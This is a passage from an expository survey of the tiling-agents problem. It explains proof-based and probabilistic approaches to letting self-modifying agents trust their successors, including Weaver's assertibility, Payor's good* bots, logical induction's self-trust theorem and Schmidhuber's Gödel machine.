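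Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar tried to build this kind of reasoning into working software. In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), they used HOL4, a proof checker for higher-order logic. They assumed that a large cardinal exists, meaning an infinite set bigger than any the usual axioms can supply, and used it to construct a model of higher-order logic inside the logic. Whatever the logic proves is true in this model. They also showed how to make a statement mean the same inside and outside the model, so that their software could go from "X is provable" to X. By assuming an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, they extended the method to a technique called model polymorphism, meant for verifying systems that replace themselves. An existing theorem prover can therefore carry out such arguments, but trusting them depends on very strong assumptions that the prover doesn't prove.

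LessWrong's reference page *Tiling Agents* lists further variations proposed by the site's users: a 2014 post on a "transfinite" version of the κ method and an early 2015 draft on agents that use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every other statement.

### Assertible instead of true

Weaver keeps the agent's general trust in its own proofs but weakens what it may infer from them. Instead of concluding that X is true, it concludes that X is *assertible*, meaning that X has a perfect rational justification. Write As(X) for "X is assertible". Weaver starts from a theory such as PA and adds axioms for As, including these:

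- If X, then As(X).
- If As(X → Y) and As(X), then As(Y).
- If As(X(n)) for every number n, then As("X(n) for every number n").

Under a further axiom, the theory's main axioms are all assertible. In any of the theory's proofs, each axiom is assertible and each rule leads from assertible lines to an assertible line, so the last line is assertible too. The theory can formalize this argument, so it proves, in a single statement, that everything it proves is assertible.

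Löb's theorem would make this theory inconsistent if it could go from As(X) to X, so Weaver leaves that step out. He argues that it would vouch for every justification at once, including justifications that had used it. He also has to give up part of ordinary logic, as the following sentence shows:

M: This sentence is not assertible.

Suppose M. By the first axiom, As(M). But M is the statement that M is not assertible, so we have a contradiction, and M is false. In ordinary logic, it follows that M is assertible. But we have just proved that M is false, so "M is false" is also assertible, and a contradiction would be assertible. Weaver therefore uses intuitionistic logic for statements about assertibility. There, refuting "M is not assertible" does not prove that M is assertible, so the argument fails.

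Weaver makes these conclusions useful by adding a rule that whenever a proof of X would permit an action, a proof of As(X) permits it too. An agent can then act on a report that another prover has proved X, or on its own log, without seeing the proof. It can also act once it has shown "X, or X is provable", because either case yields As(X). The rule also fills the gap that Goodstein sequences expose in PA. PA can prove that each sequence has a PA proof of ending. Weaver's extension of PA therefore proves that each case is assertible and, by the third axiom, that it is assertible that all the sequences end. An agent that may start only routines that finish can now approve the general Goodstein routine.

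Weaver proves that the rule of action is safe in arithmetic if the starting theory is sound, meaning that the extended theory never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible, however many times "it is assertible that" is repeated in front of the statement. Consistency is not enough, because PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is a consistent theory whose extension proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. The rule then permits any action that any proof could permit.

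The guarantee depends on an argument that the agent cannot reproduce. Weaver notes that his axioms for As remain true if "assertible" applies to every sentence, true or false. The axioms therefore give the agent no reason to treat As(X) as evidence for X. The designer knows that it is evidence because she trusts the starting theory and has read the proof, so she builds in the rule of action. If somebody later proposed replacing the rule, the agent would have no reason of its own to keep it.

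Weaver also distinguishes accepting a successor's theorems from letting it act. Letting it act is harder because the parent must approve every decision the successor might make. One solution is to use the successor only to prove theorems, without letting it act. Weaver suggests that for a self-modifying agent, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The agent could then no longer fully rewrite itself.

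His other solution resembles Fallenstein's, but it counts layers of assertibility instead of ticks. The first agent has a constant κ₁, the second κ₂, the third κ₃ and so on, with κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and the same for every later pair. The first agent may act if it proves that success is "assertible κ₁ times over", meaning that As stands κ₁ times in front of the goal. It can approve the second agent as follows:

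1. The second agent takes an action only after proving that, if it does, success is assertible κ₂ times over.
2. Everything the theory proves is assertible, so that conditional is assertible.
3. The second agent will take some action, so it is assertible that it does.
4. Therefore it is assertible that success is assertible κ₂ times over. This adds one more As to the κ₂ already there and makes κ₁.

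Line 3 needs a separate proof that the second agent will take some action, which is easy to give if that agent has a slow but certain method to fall back on.

For five agents, the constants could be 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. For an endless chain, the constants cannot be ordinary whole numbers, because those cannot decrease by 1 forever. The theory is still consistent, since any single proof uses only finitely many of the constants. Weaver calls this solution nonstandard, along with the two constructions in the 2013 draft, the guarded series and κ. He suspects that no standard solution exists unless somebody changes the problem. He suggests that we can perhaps think of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number.

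### Löb-safe logics

The derivation of Löb's theorem uses internal necessitation, □A → □□A. For beliefs, this means that an agent who believes A also believes that she believes A. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* removes this step. Without it, the derivation in the table stops at line d, and the agent can believe that her beliefs are consistent without being led to believe a contradiction.

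Without internal necessitation, some other principle has to connect the agent's beliefs with her views about them. In the first of the two proposed logics, an agent who believes A does not also believe that she fails to know A. In the second, weaker logic, she does not *know* that she fails to know A. The paper rejects the stronger principle that an agent who believes A also believes that she knows A. Since knowing implies believing, that principle would make her believe that she believes A, which brings back internal necessitation.

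This may be a fair description of people, who often have no opinion about what they believe. But an AI whose beliefs are exactly the theorems of a theory like PA cannot drop internal necessitation, because PA proves it. The logics therefore suit agents that form beliefs in some other way. The paper does not specify that way or explain how such an agent would judge a successor.

The treatment of knowledge has a more serious problem. Both logics keep the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, and the rule that if the logic proves a statement, the agent knows it. The paper insists that the agent can form sentences about her own knowledge. Consider this one:

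N: The agent does not know N.

If the agent knew N, then N would be true, so she would not know it. Therefore she doesn't know N. N is the statement that she doesn't know N, so we have proved N. By the rule, the agent then knows N, which is a contradiction. David Kaplan and Richard Montague described this kind of paradox in 1960. It doesn't use internal necessitation, so removing that step does not save the logics. We would also have to drop at least one of the other assumptions about knowledge. This argument doesn't apply to the part of the logics that deals with belief, because that part has no axiom that beliefs are true.

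### Proving that a proof will exist

Another way to weaken the requirement is to change what a parent must prove about its successor. The simplest setting for this idea is in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a post by the LessWrong user cousin_it. A program is either offered chocolate or shown another program's source code and asked whether it accepts that program as its successor. It wins if it always says yes to chocolate, as does every successor it accepts, every successor those successors accept, and so on. To avoid questions about speed, the program can consult an oracle for provability in PA.

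A program can win by taking the chocolate and refusing all successors, but then it would never improve. It can also win by accepting only exact copies of itself, but then it would reject a copy with a single comment changed. A more flexible program would accept a successor Y if PA proves that Y is a winner, but by Löb's theorem, this program rejects itself.

One proposed fix has a program X accept Y exactly when PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner", but this rule makes X accept every program, including those that refuse chocolate. Call the quoted statement Z. If X accepts Y, then Z is true, because a winner accepts only winners. Since X accepts Y exactly when PA proves Z, this argument shows in PA that if Z is provable, Z is true. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves Z, so X accepts Y. The same proof works for every Y.

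The post's own solution counts steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X accepts Y if PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. If PA is sound, X is a winner. X can't lose in one step, so nothing it accepts can either. That means X can't lose in two steps, and so on. X accepts itself, since no program can lose in fewer steps than itself. It also accepts every program that PA can prove to be a winner. But this test only compares Y with X. If X had a flaw that made it lose in five steps, a successor with the same flaw would pass.

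In May 2025, Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, used the same game to try a less comparative test. He starts with a bot that takes the chocolate and accepts Y only if PA proves that Y is good, where a good program is what cousin_it calls a winner. (Payor allows any sound theory in place of PA.) For this bot to accept itself, PA would have to prove that the bot is good. Since the bot takes the chocolate, this amounts to proving:

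for every Y, if PA proves that Y is good, then Y is good

Let Y be a program that refuses chocolate. PA can prove that Y is not good, so this case of the statement is equivalent to the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove.

Payor then replaces "good" with a new property, which we can call *good\**. A program is good\* if it takes the chocolate and, whenever it accepts a successor, PA proves that the successor is good\*. His new bot takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when PA proves that Y is good\*. For the new bot to be good\*, the following must hold:

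for every Y, if PA proves that Y is good\*, then PA proves that Y is good\*

This is trivially true, and PA proves it, so the new bot accepts itself. It only needs to know that a proof will exist each time it accepts a successor, not that the proof makes the successor safe.

The definition of good\* refers to itself only inside "PA proves that", so the technique that constructs the sentence L in Löb's theorem also constructs good\*. One reader objected that such an equation usually has infinitely many solutions, so a bot would trust exact copies of itself but not bots built on a different solution. He later withdrew the objection. If PA proves that two solutions agree on every program, then they do agree, because each solution depends on itself only through what PA proves. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that the two solutions agree.

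Payor also shows that if PA proves a program is good, it also proves the program is good\*, so the new bot accepts every successor that the old one would have accepted. The proof again uses Löb's theorem, and it works for ordinary programs because when such a program accepts a successor, PA can confirm the acceptance by running the program. In the other direction, suppose that PA is sound and a program is good\*. The program takes the chocolate, and PA proves that each successor it accepts is good\*. Since PA is sound, those successors are good\*, so they take the chocolate too, and the argument continues down the chain. A designer who trusts PA therefore knows that the new bot is a winner.

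The bot itself has not proved this. In terms of the register game, it has shown that its successor will act only on proofs, and it accepts that as enough without the trust step. This is close to a special rule for installing successors, since the bot holds a successor to a weaker standard than "the goal will be achieved". Payor accepts that the bot still has no general ability to trust its own theory. His example is a program that accepts Y when PA proves that a proof of Y's being good\* exists. If PA is sound, that program is as safe as the new bot. The new bot still rejects it, because it cannot infer "there is a proof" from "PA proves that there is a proof".

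Whether the method works also depends on the kind of goal. Suppose the task is to press a button eventually, and call a program good\* if it either presses the button or hands over to a program that PA proves to be good\*. A program that always hands over to a copy of itself is good\* exactly if PA proves that it is. The statement that it is good\* is therefore equivalent to its own provability, like Henkin's sentence, so PA proves it by Löb's theorem. The program passes the test but never presses the button. This cannot happen in the chocolate game, because each program has to take the chocolate whenever it is offered.

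Payor calls the result brittle and says another LessWrong user proposed the idea about 13 years earlier. He suspects that the difficulty comes from using one proof of fixed length to show that later proofs of every length can be trusted. PA can prove "if X has a proof of at most a million symbols, then X", because it could in principle check every possible proof up to that length. He thinks a better theory would keep track of the lengths of proofs and make his hand-built adjustment unnecessary. Another reader asked whether a bot could settle for a proof that each successor will very probably take the chocolate, with risks that shrink fast enough to keep the total small. Payor replied that the bot would still need a reason to trust the probabilities. He expected that logic could achieve anything probabilities could, once researchers had found some missing pieces.

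None of these repairs gives an agent a reason to adopt a new axiom that it cannot already prove, so a successor with stronger mathematics remains out of reach. They differ in how well they meet the other requirements:

| Repair | Approves successors without predicting them | Continues without end | Applies one standard to all actions | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herreshoff's guarded series | yes | yes | yes | The agent believes that ZFC is inconsistent and would never press the button. |
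| Series that proves only consistency | yes | yes | yes | It covers only goals whose failure a finite calculation would reveal. |
| Fallenstein's κ | yes | yes | yes | The agent proves safety for κ ticks, but cannot prove that κ is greater than 0. |
| Weaver's theorem-proving assistants | yes | yes | no | Successors may think but not act. |
| Weaver's κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ … | yes | yes | yes | The agent proves only that success is assertible, and no ordinary numbers fit an endless chain. |
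| Löb-safe logics | not addressed | not addressed | not addressed | They do not specify an agent, and their axioms for knowledge still lead to a contradiction. |
| cousin_it's step-counting rule | yes | yes | no | A successor has to be only as safe as its parent, which may be flawed. |
| Payor's good\* | yes | yes | no | The agent settles for knowing that proofs will exist, and the test fails for goals without a deadline. |

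## Whether uncertain beliefs allow an agent to trust itself

The repairs within logic all require proof, but an agent that acted on probabilities might need less. In the register game, a win adds 20 points and a loss subtracts 1,000, so writing a pair has a higher expected score than leaving the registers empty if the chance of a win exceeds 1,000 in 1,020, or about 98 per cent. A predecessor that was 99 per cent sure its successor would choose correctly could hand over without proof and expect to gain 9.8 points.

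Ordinary probability theory can't describe an agent that is unsure about mathematics, because it assumes logical omniscience. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, illustrate this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2. The rules of probability make every statement at least as likely as anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of this digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it. An agent that is unsure about mathematics has to break these rules for a while, and a theory of its beliefs must specify how.

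### Löb's argument with degrees of belief

If we replace "X is provable" in Löb's proof with "the reasoner gives X a probability of at least 0.9", or a similar figure, the proof no longer works.

The problem is with internal necessitation, □A → □□A, which holds only with a margin once probabilities replace proofs. If P(A) is at least 0.91, the reasoner can be nearly certain that P(A) is at least 0.9, or even 0.909, but not that it is at least 0.91, because exact self-knowledge leads to a separate paradox.

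Let L be equivalent to "if P(L) ≥ 0.9, then X", and suppose the reasoner can prove "if P(X) ≥ 0.8, then X". It can then follow Löb's steps to prove "if P(L) ≥ 0.91, then X". To finish the argument, it would have to prove L, which has the same conclusion but the weaker assumption that P(L) ≥ 0.9. The steps work with any threshold above 0.9 in place of 0.91, however close, but not with 0.9 itself.

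The probabilistic version of Löb's theorem is false, so no other proof of it could work. Let X be the contradiction ⊥. Suppose the reasoner knows that P(⊥) and P(not ⊥) add up to 1, and that it gives a probability close to 1 to anything it has proved, including "not ⊥". It can then prove that P(⊥) is below 0.8. So it can also prove "if P(⊥) ≥ 0.8, then ⊥", because it has proved the first half false. If Löb's theorem held for probabilities, the reasoner would then have to prove ⊥, which a consistent reasoner doesn't do. The same argument fails in PA, because PA cannot prove that it never proves ⊥.

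This shows only that one argument against self-trust does not carry over to uncertain beliefs. It leaves open whether a reasoner with these properties exists, whether a program could compute its probabilities, and how an agent should act on them. A predecessor also gains little from "if P(⊥) ≥ 0.8, then ⊥", because it needs some reason to expect that most of what its successor comes to believe will be true.

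### Knowing one's own probabilities, almost exactly

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a positive result by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Their paper, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, concerns a reasoner whose language includes a symbol for its own probabilities. The reasoner is *coherent*, meaning it gives probability 1 to every theorem and P(X) always equals P(X and Y) + P(X and not Y).

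Such a reasoner cannot know its probabilities exactly. Let S be the sentence "P(S) is below 0.5". If the reasoner knew P(S) exactly, it would reach a contradiction. A value below 0.5 would make it certain that S is true, so P(S) would be 1. A value of 0.5 or more would make it certain that S is false, so P(S) would be 0.

The paper therefore allows knowledge of any precision short of exactness. Its *reflection principle* is, for all fractions a and b:

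if a < P(X) < b, then the reasoner is certain that a < P(X) < b

This gives the following results for S:

| Suppose P(S) is | The reasoner is then certain that P(S) lies | So P(S) has to be |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | between 0.2 and 0.4, which makes S true | 1 |
| 0.7 | between 0.6 and 0.8, which makes S false | 0 |
| 0.5 | between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.499 and 0.501, and so on | any number from 0 to 1 |

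Only the last row is consistent with the value we supposed for P(S). The reasoner gives S a probability of 0.5 and knows this value to any finite number of decimal places, but it remains undecided about whether the true value is slightly below 0.5.

The principle depends on its inequalities being strict. A comment on the LessWrong post *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* quotes a version whose first half is a ≤ P(X) ≤ b. If P(X) were exactly 0.5, that version would make the reasoner certain both that P(X) is above 0.5 (take a = 0.5 and b = 0.6) and that it is below 0.5 (take a = 0.4 and b = 0.5).

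To show that a suitable P exists, the paper applies the reasoning in the table to all sentences at once. For each coherent P, it collects every coherent assignment Q that describes P correctly to within open intervals. This collection is never empty, contains every mixture of any two of its members, and has no sudden gaps as P varies. A generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some P belongs to its own collection, so it describes itself correctly. The argument would fail if Q had to describe P exactly, because the last row of the table would then allow only 0, and the permitted value would jump from 1 to 0 without ever equalling the supposed value.

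MIRI presented the result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015) instead adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth. For some sentences, the reasoner in this approach may be able to say only that the probability lies between 0 and 1.

The loophole doesn't provide a program, because no program can compute a coherent P over PA. The fixed-point proof also doesn't single out one P, even for a machine that could complete infinitely many steps. Let T be the sentence "P(T) is above 0.5". If P(T) is 1, the reasoner is certain that P(T) is above 0.5, so it is certain of T. If P(T) is 0, it is certain that P(T) is not above 0.5, so it is certain that T is false. Both assignments are stable. For Henkin's sentence, which is equivalent to its own provability, Löb's theorem shows that the sentence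 is provable. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014) grew out of an attempt to find a probabilistic version of the theorem that would settle sentences like T. The reflection principle alone allows two reasoners that disagree completely about T, and it gives a designer no basis for choosing between them.

The procrastination paradox also returns. Suppose that on day n an agent presses the button unless it gives a probability above 1 − 1/n to a later version pressing it. For every n, a coherent P can give probability 1 to "a later version will press the button" and probability 0 to "the version on day n will press it". This is coherent because no finite number of statements that particular versions won't press the button contradicts the statement that a later version will. The reflection principle doesn't rule out such a P either. An agent with this P never presses the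 button, because every day it is certain that a later version will.

The LessWrong post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* warned that the Löbian obstacle remained unresolved. Researchers still needed a computable version of the logic and a worked-out account of a self-modifying agent that used it.

### Beliefs as prices

Garrabrant and his colleagues published the computable version in 2016. Their reasoner doesn't have to be coherent on any particular day, but it must not let anyone with limited computing power make unlimited money by betting against its mistakes.

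A reasoner's beliefs can be represented as prices in a market with shares in every mathematical sentence. A share in X is worth $1 if X is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a 70 per cent belief in X. The reasoner posts prices each day and has to buy and sell at them. Meanwhile, a theorem prover publishes more theorems every day. By day n, for instance, it may have published everything that PA can prove in at most n characters.

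A trader is a program that reads the prices so far and places orders. Its running time on day n may grow as a fixed power of n, such as n³, but not as fast as 2ⁿ. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents, a trader could buy one share a day. Once the prover published the theorem, every share would be worth $1, and the trader would gain another 50 cents each day after risking only a fixed sum. A trader can also profit from sentences that PA never settles. Suppose PA proves "X or Y" but neither X nor Y. Ten shares in X at 20 cents and ten in Y at 30 cents cost $5 together and are worth at least $10, because at least one of the sentences is true.

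A trader *exploits* the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay within a fixed limit. We calculate these gains and losses by valuing the trader's shares under every assignment of "true" and "false" that fits the theorems published so far. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit.

To deal with the liar paradox, *Logical Induction* also requires traders' orders to change gradually with the price. Without this rule, a trader could buy shares in "today's price of this share is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell them at 50 cents or more. It would place an order at every price, so no price would stop it. Under the rule, there must be a price between buying and selling at which the trader does neither. The algorithm combines more and more traders into one, gives each a budget, and uses another fixed-point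 theorem, Brouwer's, to find prices that the combined trader cannot exploit. For a series of liar sentences like this one, the price approaches 50 cents.

This is an unbounded solution to part of the problem, since a programmer could write it down today. Its running time is far too long to be practical, but each day's calculation is finite, so unlike AIXI it doesn't need a machine that completes infinitely many steps.

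A logical inductor can learn patterns that its prover cannot prove in general. PA can prove each claim that a particular Goodstein sequence ends, and these claims are easy to write down, so the price of the nth claim on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if its proof appears millions of days later. Otherwise, a trader could profit by buying the underpriced shares and waiting for the proofs. PA can neither prove nor refute the general claim that every Goodstein sequence ends (assuming PA is sound), so the price of that claim settles strictly between $0 and $1.

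The same division applies to trust in axioms. A logical inductor over PA comes to assign high probability to the claim that PA has no proof of a contradiction within any length that a program can calculate from n, such as a million to the power n symbols. It does the same for ZFC if ZFC is consistent, so experience can give it some confidence in mathematics stronger than its own. But this confidence covers consistency up to a given length, not the truth of every theorem, and never becomes certainty that PA is consistent.

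In the button game, a logical inductor can keep an agent from waiting forever, because its probability for a sentence approaches 1 only if the sentence is provable. Consider an agent that uses a logical inductor over PA and waits on day n only if its probability that somebody presses the button on some day is above 1 − 1/n. If the agent waited forever, that probability would approach 1, so PA would prove that somebody presses the button. If PA is sound, somebody would press it, so the agent can't wait forever. The argument depends on the threshold rising towards 1. If the agent waited whenever its probability was above 90 per cent, the probability might settle at 95 per cent and the agent might never press.

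### What the self-trust theorem guarantees

A reasoner can have consistent expectations about its future beliefs without trusting them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner that gives X a probability of 0.5 today. It is sure that it will later work out whether X is true, and that it will then give X a probability of 0 if X is true and 1 if X is false. Its expected later probability is therefore 0.5, the same as its present one, yet it would be foolish to hand any decision to its later self.

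We want a stronger condition, roughly that if the reasoner learned that it would later give X a probability above p, it would give X a probability of at least about p now. The corresponding condition for proof-based agents is the soundness schema, □X → X. But the probabilistic condition, as stated, fails for some liar sentences. Let X be "my later probability for X is below 0.5". If the reasoner learns that its later probability will be 0.5 or more, it can conclude that X is false, and it is right to disagree with its later self.

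The theorem avoids this with a blurred threshold. Take a sequence of sentences X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, thresholds pₙ, and small positive widths δₙ, all of which an efficient program can write out. Let f(n) be a day later than n, which a program can calculate in a time that is at most a fixed power of f(n). Then define two quantities:

- Tₙ is 1 if Xₙ is true and 0 if it is false.
- Cₙ measures whether the reasoner will be confident of Xₙ on day f(n). It is 0 if the later probability is pₙ or less, 1 if it is at least pₙ + δₙ, and rises steadily in between.

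Write Eₙ for the value that a logical inductor expects on day n. The *self-trust theorem* is:

Eₙ(Tₙ × Cₙ) ≥ pₙ × Eₙ(Cₙ) − errorₙ, where errorₙ shrinks to 0 as n grows

Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the reasoner expects Cₙ to be 0.2, which roughly means a 20 per cent chance that it will later be confident of Xₙ. It must then give "I will be confident, and Xₙ will be true" a probability of at least about 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. The insane reasoner fails this test because it expects to be confident half the time but never correctly, so it gives the statement a probability of 0 when the test requires at least about 0.45.

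The theorem holds, roughly, because traders in the market can resell. If today's price of "Xₙ, provided that the later price is above 90 cents" were too low, a trader could buy it now and, if the condition was met, sell a share in Xₙ later for more than 90 cents. This argument doesn't require a proof that the reasoner is sound.

In a long series of register games, this gives a predecessor much of what it wanted from line 3. The predecessor can let its later self write a pair whenever that self is clearly more than 99 per cent confident that the pair wins, even without knowing which pair it will be. It then expects such pairs to win at least about 99 per cent of the time.

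The guarantee has gaps, and most of them matter for a full rewrite. The theorem concerns the limit of an endless series of predictions, and no program can calculate how long a logical inductor needs before its errors become small. If an agent is about to replace its proof checker on day 40, the theorem doesn't show that its predictions are reliable by then.

Small risks can also add up over many rewrites. The agent could demand higher confidence at each successive rewrite, as Wu and colleagues' system does, but the theorem guarantees only that its own error term shrinks, perhaps very slowly. If the error at rewrite n were 1/n, the errors would approach zero but their sum would grow without limit.

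The theorem also gives only a weak guarantee about rare events. If the expected value of Cₙ shrinks towards 0, the inequality holds for almost any belief the reasoner has about its accuracy in those cases. An agent that seldom considers replacing its axioms could satisfy the theorem and still be badly wrong about the consequences when it does.

Finally, the later beliefs belong to the same algorithm, running for longer on the same prover's output, so the result doesn't cover a successor of a different design. A logical inductor can come to rely on another program whose claims keep turning out to be true, which Garrabrant and colleagues compare to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results. But that trust depends on a track record, which a newly written successor doesn't have. A logical inductor also isn't an agent, since, as Garrabrant and colleagues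 acknowledge, it doesn't make decisions, even about which questions to think about next.

### From trusted beliefs to an approved successor

To see whether a logical inductor tiles, we have to add a rule for choosing actions. In a simple version, the agent chooses 0 or 1 every day. A known formula assigns the infinite sequence of choices a value between 0 and 1, with later choices counting less and less. Each day the agent makes the choice with the higher expected value. It may also consider letting another program, B, make its next few choices.

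A limited tiling result can be proved. For any fixed number of days, say ten, the agent eventually expects to gain nothing significant by giving B control for that long, so it keeps its own way of choosing. (The gain has to be measured relative to what is still at stake, because otherwise every difference would shrink toward zero.) The proof needs a strong assumption. The agent must expect as much value from "I will choose in my usual way" as from the specific choice it will in fact make, even if somebody has altered its last ten choices.

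B also has to be simple enough that the agent can write out B's choices in advance, which rules out any B that responds to the agent's own later prices or to a complicated environment. So the result covers only programs that the agent can predict, and the Vingean principle was meant to remove that restriction.

Extending ten days to an unlimited period is difficult because the agent would need more and more expectations to be accurate at once. Suppose the expectation about the kth step ahead becomes reliable only after 2ᵏ days, while the plan grows by one step a day. On day 1,000 the plan has a thousand steps, but the agent can rely on its expectations about only the first nine. It may be confident that a long plan would succeed if followed, yet not start because it isn't sure enough that it would follow every step.

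Self-modification also provides little evidence for the market to learn from. Prices become accurate because traders win or lose money when the answers arrive. If an agent never installs a new checker, bets on what would happen after installing it may never pay out, and a mistaken belief that the new checker would be a disaster can last forever. Ordinary conditional probabilities make this worse. A particular series of 20 choices between 0 and 1 may have a probability of about one in a million. To estimate the value of that series, the agent divides by its probability, so an error of one in a million in the number being divided can change the estimate from the worst possible value to the best.

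Memory loss causes a different problem. An agent should defer to its later self only if that self still knows everything relevant that the agent knows now. Suppose B controls the agent for a week, and the later agent has deleted the record of it. The later agent will assume that it made the week's choices itself, and will base its opinion about what to do next on that false history. A logical inductor doesn't have this problem, because it keeps all its past prices, but a real system that rewrites itself may well discard old data.

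The agent also has to identify which mathematical sentences describe its own situation. A logical inductor sets prices for all sentences and doesn't treat those ones differently. The limited proof deals with this by giving every trader a list of the agent's past choices. Without the list, the traders might not be able to write down the sentence on which the agent's next decision depends. After a rewrite, a description such as "whatever this program does" might still refer to the old code, even though the new code controls the machine.

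In some environments, an agent ought to change how it makes choices. Suppose a machine simulates the agent's original program every day, even after the agent rewrites itself, and penalises whichever choice that program would make. The agent would do better by installing almost any other program. A theorem that good agents always approve successors like themselves would be false here, so the theorem needs an assumption that excludes such environments but still allows the ordinary reasons for an agent to improve its own code.

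## The Gödel machine: a claim to have the missing account

Most people who work on the Löbian obstacle treat a safe full self-rewrite as an unsolved problem, but Jürgen Schmidhuber published what he considers a complete design for one before most of that work began. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can replace every part of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs, as soon as it has proved that the replacement is useful. Schmidhuber also argues that each replacement is "globally optimal". People have disagreed about the design since the problem was first raised, when Yudkowsky used it as his test case in 2004.

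### The parts of the machine

A Gödel machine runs on an ordinary computer for a single lifetime of T steps, though T may be unknown in advance. Its initial software has two parts. The *problem solver* reads inputs, sends outputs and receives rewards. It can be any existing learning algorithm, even a poor one. Meanwhile, the *proof searcher* looks for better software.

A utility function defines the machine's goal. In Schmidhuber's standard example, it is the expected total reward from the present step to the end of the machine's life. The machine's actions can shorten or lengthen that life, so unlike AIXI, it can represent its own destruction. One of his examples is a robot that needs a litre of petrol an hour and dies if it runs out or falls off a cliff.

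The machine reasons from six groups of axioms:

| Axioms about | What they describe |
|---|---|
| hardware | how each instruction changes the memory from one step to the next |
| rewards | which inputs count as rewards, and what each action costs |
| environment | whatever the designer knows about how the world responds, which may be only a set of possible probability distributions |
| mathematics | arithmetic, probability and operations on strings of symbols |
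| initial state | the contents of the memory at the start, including the machine's own program |
| utility | the goal |

The program can contain a full description of itself by the same technique that lets the sentence L in Löb's proof refer to itself.

The proof searcher tests *proof techniques*, which are programs that write proofs. It works in phases, each about twice as long as the last, and gives every technique a share of the time that depends on its length, with shorter techniques getting more. A technique with a share of one eighth runs for one step in phase 3, two in phase 4 and four in phase 5. If some technique can find a proof quickly, the search takes longer than running that technique alone by only a roughly fixed factor. For a technique 100 bits long, the factor is about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰. Theorists often ignore fixed factors, but they matter for a machine with a finite life. Hutter's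 earlier designs have a proof searcher that never changes, so they can never remove this delay. A Gödel machine can rewrite its searcher, and Schmidhuber regards this as its main advantage.

A technique can add a line to a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule to earlier lines, or recording what part of the memory currently contains. The last option is useful because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to learn its output. Another instruction deletes earlier lines to save space but keeps the lines derived from them, so the machine goes on using theorems whose proofs it has erased.

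### The theorem required for a switch

The searcher looks for a pair consisting of a new program, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*, and a proof that running it is worthwhile. The proof must end in a *target theorem* of this form:

u(state at time t₁ with switchbit = 1) > u(state at time t₁ with switchbit = 0)

Here u is the utility function, and the switchbit is a single bit of memory that starts at 0. If it is 1, the machine runs switchprog; otherwise it keeps its current software and goes on searching. The time t₁ lies slightly in the future because recognising the theorem and preparing the switch takes a few steps.

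When a proof ends in a target theorem, a checking instruction confirms that t₁ has not passed, sets the bit to 1, waits until just after t₁ and hands control to switchprog. The new program can then overwrite everything except a few parts of memory that the hardware reserves, such as the clock. It might replace the axioms with theorems that follow from them. It might even change the goal, but the old goal determines whether that change is an improvement. A new utility function that gave enormous rewards for nothing would fail this test.

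### The optimality theorem

This rule looks shortsighted. Suppose the searcher has found rewrite A, which would add 10 points to the machine's total and prevent any further rewrites. In another minute it would find rewrite B, which would add 100. The machine would apparently take A and lose the chance of B.

Schmidhuber's *global optimality theorem* is meant to exclude this. It applies to any utility function that can be written as a formula, and it assumes that the axioms are consistent. If the machine has proved the target theorem for a program, the theorem states, then starting that program has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one later. The proof is short:

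1. If the switchbit is 0, the machine continues to search, so the right-hand side of the target theorem includes the benefit of every rewrite it would later find and carry out.
2. Suppose that waiting for one of those rewrites would be at least as good as switching now. Then the target theorem is false.
3. If the axioms are consistent, the machine could not have proved a false target theorem.
4. It did prove the theorem, so switching now is better than waiting.

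In the example, continuing to search is worth almost 100 points, so the target theorem for A is false and the machine waits for B. If A allowed further rewrites, its value would include the later benefit of B, and the machine might reasonably take A first.

The third step needs more than consistency. Suppose an axiom about the environment states that a certain lever gives three points, when it gives nothing. This axiom need not contradict the others, but it lets the machine prove that a program for pulling the lever all day is an excellent replacement. The theorem therefore needs axioms that prove only true target theorems. Consistency is enough in special cases, such as a finite life in a predictable world that the axioms describe completely and correctly. In that case, as in the register game, a finite calculation would expose any false claim.

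"Globally optimal" also has a narrow meaning. The rule compares a rewrite only with what the present searcher would go on to do. If the benefit of rewrite B does not follow from the axioms, or if the searcher would need longer than the machine's remaining life to prove it, the comparison excludes B. Rewrite A can then be globally optimal even if B is ten times better. Schmidhuber does say that the optimality is relative to the machine's resources, its initial search strategy and the limits of proof.

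### Replacing a slow subroutine

Suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left to run and earns a point for every puzzle it solves. Its present subroutine solves one puzzle every ten steps. Its proof searcher has found a subroutine that needs only five, and the hardware axioms imply that no program can do better. Any switch takes 20 steps, and finding another proof would take at least ten more. Since there is nothing left to improve, the new program consists of only the fast subroutine, without a proof searcher.

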